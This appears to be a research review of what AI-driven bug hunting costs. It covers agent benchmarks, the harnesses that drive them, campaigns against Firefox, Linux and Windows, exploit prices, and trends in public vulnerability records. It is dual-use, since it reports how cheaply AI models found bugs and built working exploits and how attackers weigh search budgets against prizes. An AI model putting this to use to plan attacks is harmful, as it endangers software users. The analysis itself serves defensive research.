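Three of the 12 targets accounted for 186 of the 248 bugs, or 75%. All three read the contents of disk images, and an attacker can reach them by getting someone to open an image or plug in a USB drive. In these three programs, 33 of every 1,000 functions that at least one model examined contained a reported bug, compared with 3.2 of every 1,000 in the other nine.

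Sol's lead over Opus 5 comes entirely from the three disk-image programs, where it found 99 bugs to Opus's 39. In the other nine programs, Sol and Opus each found 17. At least 26 of the 43 bugs that Sol found in the third million therefore came from the disk-image programs, so its late finds mainly show that those three programs still had many undiscovered bugs.

In the nine other programs, Sol found fewer than two bugs on average in a day. The surge is therefore weak evidence about what Sol would find in well-tested software. In the buggy programs, Sol may still have been at an early stage of the search, where doubling the search nearly doubles the number of bugs found.

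### What agents spend their budget on

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, timed 300 searches for bugs in open-source projects by agents running one model, Qwen3.8-Flash. Checking a suspected bug took 11.1 times as long as forming the suspicion, though this ratio is probably somewhat too high because unclear steps counted as checking. In an average run, the agent formed 32 suspicions, started checking 24 and abandoned 15 of those checks, so it reached a conclusion on only nine.

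A larger budget can pay for checks the agent skipped or abandoned. It can't help if the agent never suspected the right flaw, and a badly designed agent can waste it. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) studied 200 attempts to crash open-source programs with known flaws. They ran the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in several harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. The model solved all ten tasks for $8.58 in one harness and five for $49.34 in another. Lu and Chen ran each setting only once, but the gap persisted when they tried four cost-saving methods. Across the original setup and those four variations, the model succeeded in all 50 attempts in the first harness and 21 of 50 in the second.

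The expensive harness cuts off the older part of its history, so the agent may have had to work out the same things again. Across all 200 attempts, understanding the code and reasoning about how to trigger a flaw used 60.4% of the tokens. In 38 attempts, the agent never tested an input, and all 38 failed.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Discovery or Memorization?* whether a bigger budget helps agents find flaws they had missed. The flaws in the study break an application's own rules instead of crashing it. In one, a user with read-only access could create a login token in an administrator's name. The researchers disguised each application so that a model couldn't recall the published flaw, and allowed 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. They then retested ten flaws that all six agents had missed, adding two newer models and raising the limits to 60 minutes and $50.

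Only eight of the 160 new attempts succeeded, and five of those finished within the old limits, so the extra budget can account for at most three successes. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the newer models, produced four of the eight. The providers' safeguards blocked 21 attempts, including every one by the other newer model, GPT-6 Astra. Seven of the ten flaws remained unsolved.

This fits Sanfilippo's view better than DeepBinary does, though the ten flaws were bound to be hard because they were chosen from those every agent had missed. The type of flaw probably matters too. An agent knows it has found something when Windows crashes, but when an application grants a forbidden request, the reply looks like any other success, and the agent has to work out that the user should have been refused. In the first round, 35% of failures happened because agents didn't work out such rules, more than for any other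 reason.

### Better tools instead of more tokens

A better harness can find more bugs with the same model. In *CODE-AUGUR*, Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026) built one that makes the agent write down why it judges a piece of code safe. If the agent assumes that a count never exceeds 184, for example, it adds a check for this to the program, and a fuzzer then looks for inputs that make the check fail. A failed check reveals either a bug or a mistake in the agent's understanding of the code.

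With up to four hours and $100 per target, Code-Augur found 34% to 370% more bugs than two other systems using the same model. The 370% figure comes from a comparison in which the other system found only ten bugs. Code-Augur with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro also found more bugs than either of the other systems with the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The agents had the same budget limit but spent different amounts. With Sonnet, an average search cost $45.41 in Code-Augur and $16.04 in Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Over the 36 searches, that is roughly $14 per bug for Code-Augur and $7 for Claude Code. Code-Augur's extra bugs cost about $29 each, so part of its advantage is that it keeps spending and finding bugs after Claude Code has stopped.

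Weaker models seem to gain most from this kind of help. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, looked for flaws in a live program that manages access to AI models. A detailed prompt raised GLM-5.1's average from 30.5 flaws to 71.5, but GPT-5.5's only from 80 to 86.5. Free, well-designed harnesses could therefore narrow the gap between a volunteer with a cheap model and an attacker with an expensive one, though attackers with cheap models can use them too.

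Even Sol depends on its tools. In DeepBinary, it found 67% fewer bugs without the disassembler and 37% fewer when Kim and colleagues removed function and data names from the programs. Without the names, it found 44 bugs with 2 million tokens per target, about as many as it found with 1 million when it had them. Doubling the token budget therefore roughly made up for the missing names, and a rich attacker can easily afford to do that.

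### The same search twice

Two identical searches by an AI agent can give different results. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on ten small web applications. They work for Snyk, which sells a conventional code scanner, and they used that scanner's 44 findings as the reference list. The models' findings on the list were usually repeatable, with 134 of 158 appearing in all five runs. Of the 161 findings outside the list, 80 appeared in only one run.

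Snyk has an interest in making AI reviews look unreliable next to its own product. A finding missing from its list also isn't necessarily wrong. In one application, all 25 runs reported a flaw that Snyk's scanner had missed and that Tal and colleagues think is probably real. In another, all 25 runs reported a database attack against code that never contacts a database. Repeated runs show how consistently a finding is reported, but someone still has to check whether it is true.

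The most expensive configuration, Opus 4.7 at its highest effort, cost 5.7 times as much per run as Opus 4.6 at medium effort. It found slightly more of the reference list (71% against 68%) but scored lower overall because 30% of its reports were outside the list, compared with under 9% for the cheaper configuration. A maintainer who has to read every report could be better off with the cheaper one.

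Some findings appear in every run and others appear only once, a split that resembles the S-curves for fuzzing. Repeating the search can collect the occasional ones. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran each of 24 combinations of model and harness twice. Depending on the combination, an average run found between 68% and 91% of what its combination found across both runs, so doubling the search added between about 10% and 47% more findings.

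### More runs or more models?

Galea Curmi and Wilde conclude that no single model is enough. All 24 combinations together found 265 flaws, while the best model, GLM-5.3, found 160. Thirty-eight flaws were each found by only one model. But the combined total comes from 48 runs, and GLM-5.3 had only two. It averaged 121 flaws per run, so its second run added 39. If every further doubling of the runs also added 39, 48 runs of GLM-5.3 alone would find about 340. They might well find fewer, but the experiment can't show that using many models works better than running one model many times.

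DeepBinary allows a fairer comparison by counting only the bugs that still crashed Windows in September. Sol found 46 of these in the main test. The other six models added 24 more for about $21,700, while ten additional runs of Sol added at least 79 for $27,500. Repeating the best model was clearly the better use of a large budget.

The eleven repeated runs still missed 21 bugs that the main test found, though some of these may have come from Sol's own third million tokens. Only 16 of the 70 bugs in the main test turned up in more than one model's results. Adding a different model can therefore be worthwhile if it is cheap, and DeepSeek's entire search of 12 targets cost $208. A defender with a few thousand dollars would probably do best to run the most productive model several times and add one or two cheap models from other developers. A volunteer with $20 could run DeepSeek on one program.

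On average, each bug found in the eleven repeated Sol runs appeared in only 2.6 of them. If a defender searches only once, an attacker who runs the same model on the same program can therefore expect to find some bugs the defender missed, even without spending more.

Sol's 28 new bugs per doubling across 12 targets come to about 2.3 per target. The figure is about 0.36 for flaws that could let an attacker run code or gain extra privileges. Both are averages over very uneven targets and assume a straight line between the results for one run and eleven. But in the two-budget formula, a defender needed a yield as low as about 0.015 to hold out against an attacker with a hundred times the money, and the yields for these parts of Windows were far above that.

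### After the fixes

None of these studies fixed the bugs an agent found and then searched the repaired program again, as a defender would. A government could also search each target for much longer than a day, and most of the studies ran each setting only once or twice. Yields could fall quickly after the first few hundred bugs are fixed, or agents could keep finding new ones for years.

Microsoft's updates can partly substitute for a defender's own search. Between January and September 2026, they stopped 138 of the 248 findings in the main DeepBinary test, including 54 of the 64 most serious. Over the same period, Microsoft fixed 228 vulnerabilities in the 12 targets, of which the seven models had found only 58. A defender who had run all seven models and fixed everything they reported would still have left about three-quarters of those vulnerabilities unfixed.

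## AI searches of real software and what each bug cost

Companies have also used AI agents to look for bugs in widely used software with millions of users, and a few have published what the search cost. Their figures range from $50 to more than $1,000 per bug, depending largely on what each figure covers.

Google's bug-finding agent, Big Sleep, found its first zero-days in real software in 2024, according to Lbath and colleagues. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that the agent found flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and graphics code in 2025. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build systems that find and repair flaws automatically. The finalists' systems found 18 zero-days in open-source software already in use, according to *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili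 and colleagues, 2026). Early in the contest, the teams had relied more on older methods such as fuzzing because the language models were much weaker.

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that after a month, the first partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single run on the Linux kernel that confirmed 948 vulnerabilities and wrote patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million in model fees.

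### The $50 bug

The best-known price for finding bugs with AI comes from a search of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD's code. The model first scored files from 1 to 5 for how likely they were to contain an interesting bug. Each agent then started from a different file, beginning with the highest-scoring, and was told little more than to find a vulnerability. A final agent filtered out trivial reports.

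A thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious, found in a run that cost under $50, was a mistake Provos made in 1998 that lets an attacker crash an OpenBSD machine over the network.

Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure only makes sense in hindsight, since nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. Suppose one run in a thousand finds this bug and a run costs $20 on average. Someone looking for it without a hint should then expect to spend $20,000, or 400 times the price of the successful run.

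That money also paid for the other findings, so the campaign's average cost per finding is a fairer measure. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, which puts the average at $417 to $833 at most. A confirmed vulnerability costs more, because some of the findings may be duplicates or harmless and the figure leaves out the time people spent checking them.

A defender deciding whether to pay for another thousand runs needs to know what the next bug will cost, which could be far more than the average. If the campaign found 36 bugs and followed the fuzzing law, each of the ten doublings from one run to a thousand added about 3.6 bugs. Another thousand runs would then cost a second $20,000 and find 3.6 more, at roughly $5,600 each. If the agents rarely found the same bug twice, the second thousand runs might find nearly as many bugs as the first.

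Hindsight can also make a cheap model look better than it is. Davi Ottenheimer, who runs the security consultancy flyingpenguin, tested two of Anthropic's cheaper models with a custom harness. They found eight vulnerabilities in two minutes for 75 cents, and two of them matched bugs that Mythos Preview had found, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Ottenheimer says the fear of Mythos is marketing. His test suggests that cheap models can recognize some of the same bugs, but Pesoli and colleagues point out that a model has much less searching to do when it is directed to the right part of a program. If Ottenheimer chose code in which Mythos had already found bugs, his 75-cent figure depends on hindsight, as the $50 figure does.

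Carlini and colleagues also ran Mythos Preview several hundred times on FFmpeg, the video tool from the fuzzing experiments, for about $10,000. It found several important vulnerabilities. One resembles the photo library's caption bug. The code counts pieces of a video frame with a 32-bit number but stores the count in 16-bit slots. Fuzzers and human reviewers had missed this bug for 16 years. Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit. Pesoli and colleagues object to using a bug's age to measure the model's skill, because someone may have known privately for years about a bug that nobody had publicly fixed.

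### Firefox, searched again and again

Diminishing returns are easier to see in Firefox, because several models have searched it in turn. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 files over two weeks, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, 22 of which were vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. According to Anthropic, that is almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as were fixed in Firefox in all of 2025.

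Mythos Preview then found 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, released in April. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

The better model accounts for only part of the twelvefold jump from 22 to 271. Between the two searches, Mozilla built its own harness on top of its fuzzing equipment and ran many agents in parallel, each on one file. Opus 4.6 had already found many more bugs in early trials of that harness.

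Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said in April that the work wasn't finished but Mozilla had "turned the corner" (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to TechSpot, he describes AI review as an intensive phase that software has to pass through. If he is right, later searches should find fewer bugs.

So far, Firefox has not clearly run short of bugs for AI searches to find. Mozilla listed 76 vulnerabilities at the end of September (Antipov, *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*, 2026). A month later, Firefox 159 contained 167 security fixes (TecStudio, *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialized for security work, found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, according to The Hacker News (*OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps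 Find 81 Firefox Flaws*, 2026) and other outlets. Those 81, found after months of further searching and fixing, are 45% as many as Mythos Preview had contributed to Firefox 150.

Two changes at Mozilla make these counts hard to compare with April's. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla used to bundle many internally found memory bugs into one public record and now gives each bug its own. Firefox 150 had 316 bugs in three such records, so anyone counting records would see a rise that didn't happen. Mozilla also moved to a faster release cycle in September. Each release now collects fewer weeks of fixes, which makes 167 in one release look closer to April's pace.

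Holley could still be right that the bugs are finite, because the models and tools improved between searches and programmers kept adding code. Mozilla could separate these effects by running Mythos Preview again, with April's settings and budget, on the parts of Firefox that haven't changed. If it found only a handful of bugs, the April search had already found nearly all the bugs that model can find.

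### Linux, Chrome and OpenBSD

The cleanest comparison of two models comes from the Linux kernel. With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol produced working exploits for 166 kernel vulnerabilities and GPT-6 Cyber for 948, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The newer model therefore exploited at least 782 vulnerabilities that the older one did not. Google had fuzzed the kernel continuously since 2016, and Bajaj and colleagues had found about 200 distinct crashes in it with the help of AI.

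DeepBinary, the Windows test, allows a rough estimate of how many repeated runs would match that improvement. One run of GPT-6 Sol on DeepBinary found 29 bugs on average, and each doubling of the runs added about 28. If GPT-5.6 Sol's results on Linux grew in the same proportion, it would need about 30 runs to find 5.7 times as many flaws as it found in one. This fits Sanfilippo's argument that a better model can beat a bigger budget, though checking the estimate would require repeated runs on Linux.

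*OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that about a third of the 948 flaws were already under public discussion. This overlap suggests that different parties now find many of the same Linux bugs. That helps defenders, because an attacker's secret flaw is more likely to become public and get fixed.

Google has searched Chrome with AI several times. After Big Sleep found bugs in 2025, the Chrome team built a Gemini-based harness in early 2026. One bug it found offered a way out of the isolated process that displays web pages and had been in the code for more than 13 years. The team then added more models and a collection of Chrome's past flaws for the agents to consult. In June, Chrome fixed a record 429 flaws, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026), so more than a year of AI searching had not yet reduced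 the number.

Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which OpenBSD's vulnerabilities declined after years of audits. Mythos Preview then found several dozen more. Curl's maintainers had also been fixing bugs found with AI for some time before the scan in autumn 2026 found another five vulnerabilities.

In most of these cases, the later search used a better model or better tools, so we can't tell much from them about how quickly one model stops finding new bugs. They do show that after each big improvement in the models, defenders need to pay for another AI review of code that has already passed one.

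### From a suspicion to a fix

Whether a bug costs $89 or $5,000 depends partly on how far the finder takes it. The cost model of Pesoli and colleagues gives a separate price to each stage:

- cost per candidate report = G / N
- cost per confirmed vulnerability = (G + V) / (N × s)
- cost per vulnerability with proven impact = (G + V + I) / (N × s × e)
- cost per accepted fix = (G + V + R + T) / (N × s)

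As before, G is the cost of searching, V is the cost of checking, R is the cost of preparing repairs, and T is the cost of getting them reviewed and released. N is the number of candidates, and s is the share of candidates that are vulnerabilities. I is the cost of finding out what an attacker could do with those vulnerabilities, and e is the share of them that are exploitable.

The February search of Firefox gives N = 112 and s = 22/112. The other numbers are hypothetical. Suppose the search cost $10,000 and people's time costs $150 an hour. Checking takes one hour per report, proving impact takes eight hours per vulnerability, preparing a repair takes eight hours, and reviewing and releasing it takes four. Suppose also that half the vulnerabilities are exploitable.

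| Result | Calculation | Cost each |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate report | $10,000 / 112 | $89 |
| Confirmed vulnerability | $26,800 / 22 | $1,218 |
| Vulnerability with proven impact | $53,200 / 11 | $4,836 |
| Accepted fix | $66,400 / 22 | $3,018 |

Free computing would lower the cost of an accepted fix by only 15%, to $2,564. If a second $10,000 search of the repaired program produced 20 reports, of which four were vulnerabilities, each accepted fix would cost $5,050, half of it for computing. People's time is therefore the larger expense in early searches, but a race in computing budgets matters more as bugs get scarcer.

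Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 reports from February described real bugs, including the 90 that weren't vulnerabilities. Most of the bugs evidently had no security importance. Checking reports has also become easier since then. Mozilla's harness runs a test file before it reports anything, and a Mozilla engineer counted fewer than 15 false positives in total, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*.

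OpenAI's Linux run automated nearly everything up to the patch. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the run's cost at about $1,280 per vulnerability. If each of the 948 patches took four hours of human work to review and release, the total would be about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person, and would add $600 to the cost of each fix.

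Mozilla's computing bill was small because Anthropic and OpenAI gave it free use of their models, so its main cost was labor. More than 100 people contributed code to the spring campaign. 何 reports that by November the Firefox team was devoting 27% of its engineering effort to security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier. A project with one volunteer has no one to reassign to security fixes, even if it gets the models free.

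### Why a cheap bug isn't a cheap exploit

An attacker doesn't pay for repairs or releases and can stop at the first vulnerability that works. Against that, the attacker needs an exploit, and buyers pay far more for some of those than any AI search has cost per bug:

| What the buyer gets | Price |
|---|---|
| A Windows flaw, reported to Microsoft | About $5,200 on average |
| A working Linux kernel exploit, entered in Google's competition | $10,000 |
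| A remote attack on an Apple device that needs no click, reported to Apple | Up to $2 million |
| A Chrome zero-day, sold to Crowdfense (2024) | Up to $3 million |
| An Android zero-day, sold to Crowdfense (2024) | Up to $5 million |
| An iPhone zero-day, sold to Crowdfense (2024) | $5–7 million |

The Windows figure comes from *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026), whose AI agent found 39 zero-days that earned $203,000 in rewards. Bajaj and colleagues won the $10,000 and cite Apple's offer in their October 2026 paper. The three broker prices come from Pesoli and colleagues and predate the current models.

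Five million dollars would pay for about 6,000 findings at the highest OpenBSD average of $833 each. Crowdfense's customers want a secret, reliable way into a fully updated phone, which most findings can't provide. The OpenBSD bug only crashes the machine, and a high-severity Firefox bug usually needs a second bug to get past the browser's isolation. The price of a phone exploit also has to cover the months of work that led to nothing, and buyers pay extra when nobody else has the exploit.

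AI has been getting better at turning bugs into exploits, though. In early 2026, Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to write exploits for known Firefox flaws. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice, at about $2,000 per exploit, in a test version of the browser with important protections removed. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Even if the repeat cost ten times as much in total, each exploit would have cost about $220.

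Bajaj and colleagues' agent, running Opus 4.6, spent two days failing to get past one of the Linux kernel's protections before a human expert found a way. Later in 2026, OpenAI's pipeline produced working kernel exploits for 948 of the 1,724 vulnerabilities it had reproduced (55%), without help from a human expert.

These exploits turn an ordinary user of a Linux machine into its administrator. An attacker still has to get onto the machine first, which is one reason they cost so much less than a remote attack on a phone. Pesoli and colleagues expect the price gap to widen, with simple reports getting cheaper while complete, reliable attacks stay expensive. That seems plausible as long as at least one step of the attack remains hard. If AI makes every step cheap, high broker prices will be difficult to sustain because many more people could supply the exploits.

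### How the prize limits the search

Even a rich criminal has no reason to spend more on a search than it is likely to earn, and the two-budget formula gives an idea of where that limit lies. It puts the attacker's chance of finding at least one bug at

1 − (1 + m/n)^(−1.44c)

where n is the defender's search budget, m is the attacker's and c is the yield per doubling. The attacker's first dollar adds about 1.44 × c / n to that chance, and each later dollar adds less. If the prize is worth W dollars, the search loses money from the first dollar once

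n > 1.44 × c × W

At c = 0.75, a defender would have to spend about $108,000 to deter an attacker who stands to gain $100,000, and $5.4 million if the prize is $5 million. At c = 0.015, those figures fall to about $2,200 and $108,000. The condition doesn't include the attacker's wealth, so the spending needed to deter someone who only wants a profit rises with the value of the prize, however rich the attacker is.

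If a new model did the same work for a hundredth of the price, a $5.4 million search would deter attackers only as much as a $54,000 one until the defender searched again. The condition also assumes that every bug is exploitable. Good isolation makes exploits more expensive or less likely to work, which lowers W and therefore the amount the defender needs to spend.

W can be very large for widely used software. One Firefox exploit may work against any of about 200 million users, so an attacker can justify spending more on a search than any single victim would be worth. Governments are even harder to deter by raising the cost of an attack, because an agency that wants one dissident's messages isn't trying to make money.

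An attacker with a cheaper way in will spend less on zero-days, however valuable the target. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which 22% of breaches began with stolen or misused passwords, 20% with exploited vulnerabilities and 16% with phishing. Attackers can also build exploits cheaply from published fixes. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. For about $1,000 of computing, the model built an attack that could read a user's files and steal saved passwords when the user merely opened a web page. The attack works only until users install the update, but a few days may be enough for a criminal.

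## Public vulnerability records: is the supply of bugs running out?

Defenders can end the race by searching for vulnerabilities only if there are few enough to run out. If they are plentiful, searching barely helps. Spring argues in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that paying people to find flaws makes sense if few are left, but that the money is better spent on quick patching and resilience if there are always more.

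Spring quotes two security writers whose views fall between these extremes. Dan Geer thought vulnerabilities were scarce enough for a buyer to corner the world market in them, which would fail if sellers could always find more. Bruce Schneier thought they were plentiful but unevenly spread, so removing the easy ones still does a lot of good. Schneier's view is close to the results of the fuzzing experiments.

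### The dispute before AI

*Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) looked for signs that years of finding and fixing vulnerabilities were using up the supply. If they were, people should report fewer vulnerabilities in a given version of a program as it gets older. The paper used ICAT, a US government index of published vulnerabilities, to follow four operating systems from their release: Windows NT 4.0 (111 vulnerabilities), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). It found no reliable decline in reports for any of them.

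He also grouped vulnerabilities by the year in which the flawed code first appeared. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all 1,391 vulnerabilities he could date gave a half-life of about 2.5 years, but this exaggerates the decline, because a recent program can't yet have any old bugs. Severe flaws disappeared no faster than the rest.

These numbers were too small to rule out a decline. The best-fitting lines for FreeBSD and Red Hat fell by roughly three-quarters over Rescorla's roughly three years of data, but neither fall was statistically significant. Because the test could miss a drop that large, it provides little evidence about whether bugs run out.

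Ozment and Schechter repeated the test with better data in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long made security a priority and every change to its code is public. They read old versions of the code to find when each of the 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 first appeared. Eighty-seven had been there from the start. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. The decline was slow, though. It took more than two and a half years for the first half of the 87 to surface. Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had used a smaller data set and predicted a faster decline.

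Ozment and Schechter also estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end, which would leave about 42. This estimate is doubtful because the model behind it sets no limit on the number of flaws. They used Musa's logarithmic model, the only one of seven that fitted the data acceptably. In it, the number of flaws found grows with the logarithm of time, much like the constant-c law for fuzzing, so the declining rate of discovery gives no reason to expect an end. With their starting rate of 0.051 reports a day and final rate of 0.024, the model predicts about 50 more old flaws in the next seven and a half years, which is already more than the 42 supposedly left, and further flaws after that.

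Neither study could measure how hard people were looking for flaws, and reports of old flaws would also fall if researchers lost interest in old code. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software and found that the number of fixes rose and fell with the number of people making them. That pattern could appear whether or not the bugs were running out.

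In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and concluded that both had become less vulnerable by 2020. Yet Claude Mythos Preview found many more flaws in both in 2026, including the OpenBSD bug from November 1998, which was in the code for nearly all of the period Ozment and Schechter studied. A falling count before 2026 therefore showed that people were finding fewer flaws with the tools of the time, but it didn't show that few were left.

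### The records of 2026

The largest recent dataset comes from Lbath and colleagues, who used the CVE list, the main public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. As of October 31, 2026, the list held 304,028 records published since 2018. Lbath and colleagues compared the number of records, their severity scores and the finders they credit. Where possible, they also determined each flaw's age by looking up the release that introduced it.

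| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Records published, January to October | 39,638 | 89,749 |
| Share rated Critical or High | 46% | 56% (July to October) |
| Different finders credited, January to October | 3,987 | 10,326 |
| Records naming an AI system as finder | 268 | 2,290 (January to October) |

The monthly count of public vulnerability records rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October, with increases in every class of vulnerability. Two-thirds of the rise came from records issued by GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel project, Chrome and Microsoft. Records that companies and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, while those from outsiders such as bug bounty programs rose 1.6 times.

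The share of records rated Critical or High (at least 7 on a ten-point scale) went up, whereas a flood of trivial reports would have lowered the average severity. The increase remains when Lbath and colleagues compare only the same issuers or the same types of flaw. But it is less dramatic as part of a longer trend, since the share among the same issuers rose from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024 and 46% in 2025.

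Old bugs are the most relevant to whether the supply is running out. From July to October 2026, monthly reports of severe bugs at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent as in 2025. Most of that increase reflected the general rise in reports. Among bugs of known age, the share that were at least ten years old rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Lbath and colleagues could date most Linux kernel bugs but only 2% to 3% of the others, so the finding may not apply to software in general.

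The study can't show how much of the surge is due to AI. Records that name an AI system account for about 4% of the increase over 2025. The true contribution must be higher, though by an unknown amount, because most records name no tool and 57% of the 2026 records name no finder. First-time finders received 70% of the credits in 2026, up from 51% the year before. That would make sense if AI had made the work easier for newcomers, but the records don't show how the newcomers found the bugs.

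One record can also cover several bugs, as Mozilla's did before it switched to separate records for its memory bugs. If other large issuers made similar changes, the count would rise without anyone finding more bugs. Lbath and colleagues ask finders to publish how many programs they searched, and they ask the organizations that coordinate reports to have each record include the tool used to find the bug. With both pieces of information, researchers could compare discoveries with the effort behind them.

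### Clearing a backlog, or fishing from an endless supply?

Some people who work on this software expect the surge to pass. Lbath and colleagues cite such forecasts, including one reported from the 2026 summit of Linux kernel maintainers. On this view, the surge comes from a backlog of flaws that built up over decades and that AI has suddenly made it possible to find. Once maintainers have gone through the existing code, they will mostly deal with bugs in new code, which they can check before release.

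Gaynor and Stenberg doubt that fixing bugs one at a time will ever exhaust the supply. The old bugs are also consistent with their view. If a better tool still finds severe flaws in code that people have audited for years, the next tool may do the same.

Lbath and colleagues find no sign of exhaustion so far in the code they could date. This is weak evidence against a backlog, because someone emptying a large store quickly would also find a lot at first. The two views make different predictions for 2027:

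| What to watch | If it is a backlog | If the supply doesn't run out |
|---|---|---|
| Records per month | Peak and then fall, even if people search more | Stay high or rise as people search more |
| Severe bugs over ten years old | Become rare in code that people have searched | Keep turning up, especially after a new model comes out |
| Different finders reporting the same bug | A growing share of reports | No steady growth |

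Lbath and colleagues sketch a version of the first outcome in which the surge peaks and then halves every 10 to 24 months, which would leave it at 44% to 71% of its peak after a year. They base this partly on what happened after earlier waves of fuzzing and auditing.

A fall of that size wouldn't prove that bugs are running out, however, because level spending on search can cause a similar fall even if the supply never ends. Suppose that all the searching so far equals four months of work at today's rate, and that this rate stays constant. The next month adds a quarter to the total search, or 0.32 of a doubling. The same month a year later adds a sixteenth, or 0.09 of a doubling. If each doubling finds the same number of bugs, so that the supply never ends, the monthly count falls by 73% over the year.

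The monthly count nearly quadrupled in 2026. It would have stayed flat if total search effort had doubled every two months and each doubling had found the same number of bugs. Either the doublings came faster and faster, better models found more bugs per doubling, or issuers changed how they count, and probably all three happened.

The Linux kernel is the best place to look for an answer in 2027, because the ages of most of its bugs are known and several companies search it heavily. If severe old kernel bugs become rare while those companies keep spending more and releasing better models, that will be good evidence for the backlog view. A fall in the total number of records will be much weaker evidence.

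### Do two searchers find the same bugs?

Even if the supply never runs out, a defender's search can still hurt an attacker who has found the same bugs, so rediscovery matters about as much as the size of the stock. The two are also connected. Rescorla points out that if all flaws are equally easy to find, the chance of rediscovering one can't be higher than the share of all flaws that people ever find, and that share is tiny when the stock is huge.

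Thor Lancelot Simon objected to Rescorla's assumption at the time, writing on a cryptography mailing list that in his experience other people tended to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla agreed that the question was open and needed more study.

The low estimate of 5.7% a year comes from Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 whose owners had kept them private. It measures the collision rate, which is the share of vulnerabilities that others independently discover and disclose in a given period. The rate depends heavily on the length of that period. It was under 1% in the first 90 days, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, and 40% after 14 years, as CyberScoop reported. At a steady 5.7% a year, it would have reached 56% after 14 years, so the flaws that stayed secret longest were presumably harder to find than the rest.

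A study from Harvard's Belfer Center found a much higher rate, with 15–20% of vulnerabilities discovered at least twice within a year. For Android, the rate was 13.9% within 60 days and 20% within 90. For Chrome, it was 12.57% within 60 days. The rate across the full dataset generally rose over eight years, reaching 19.6% in 2016. The study combined these rates with an estimate of how many vulnerabilities the US National Security Agency held, and suggested that rediscovery of vulnerabilities the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

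Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. Many people search Chrome and Android, so collisions there should be common. RAND's exploits belonged to people with good reason to choose flaws that would stay hidden, and RAND could count a collision only when the flaw became public. Lawfare notes that critics of government secrecy worry instead about how often a rival agency finds the same flaw and keeps quiet. No public record would show that. An exploit seller quoted in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* put the usual life of an exploit at about one year, compared with RAND's average of 6.9 years.

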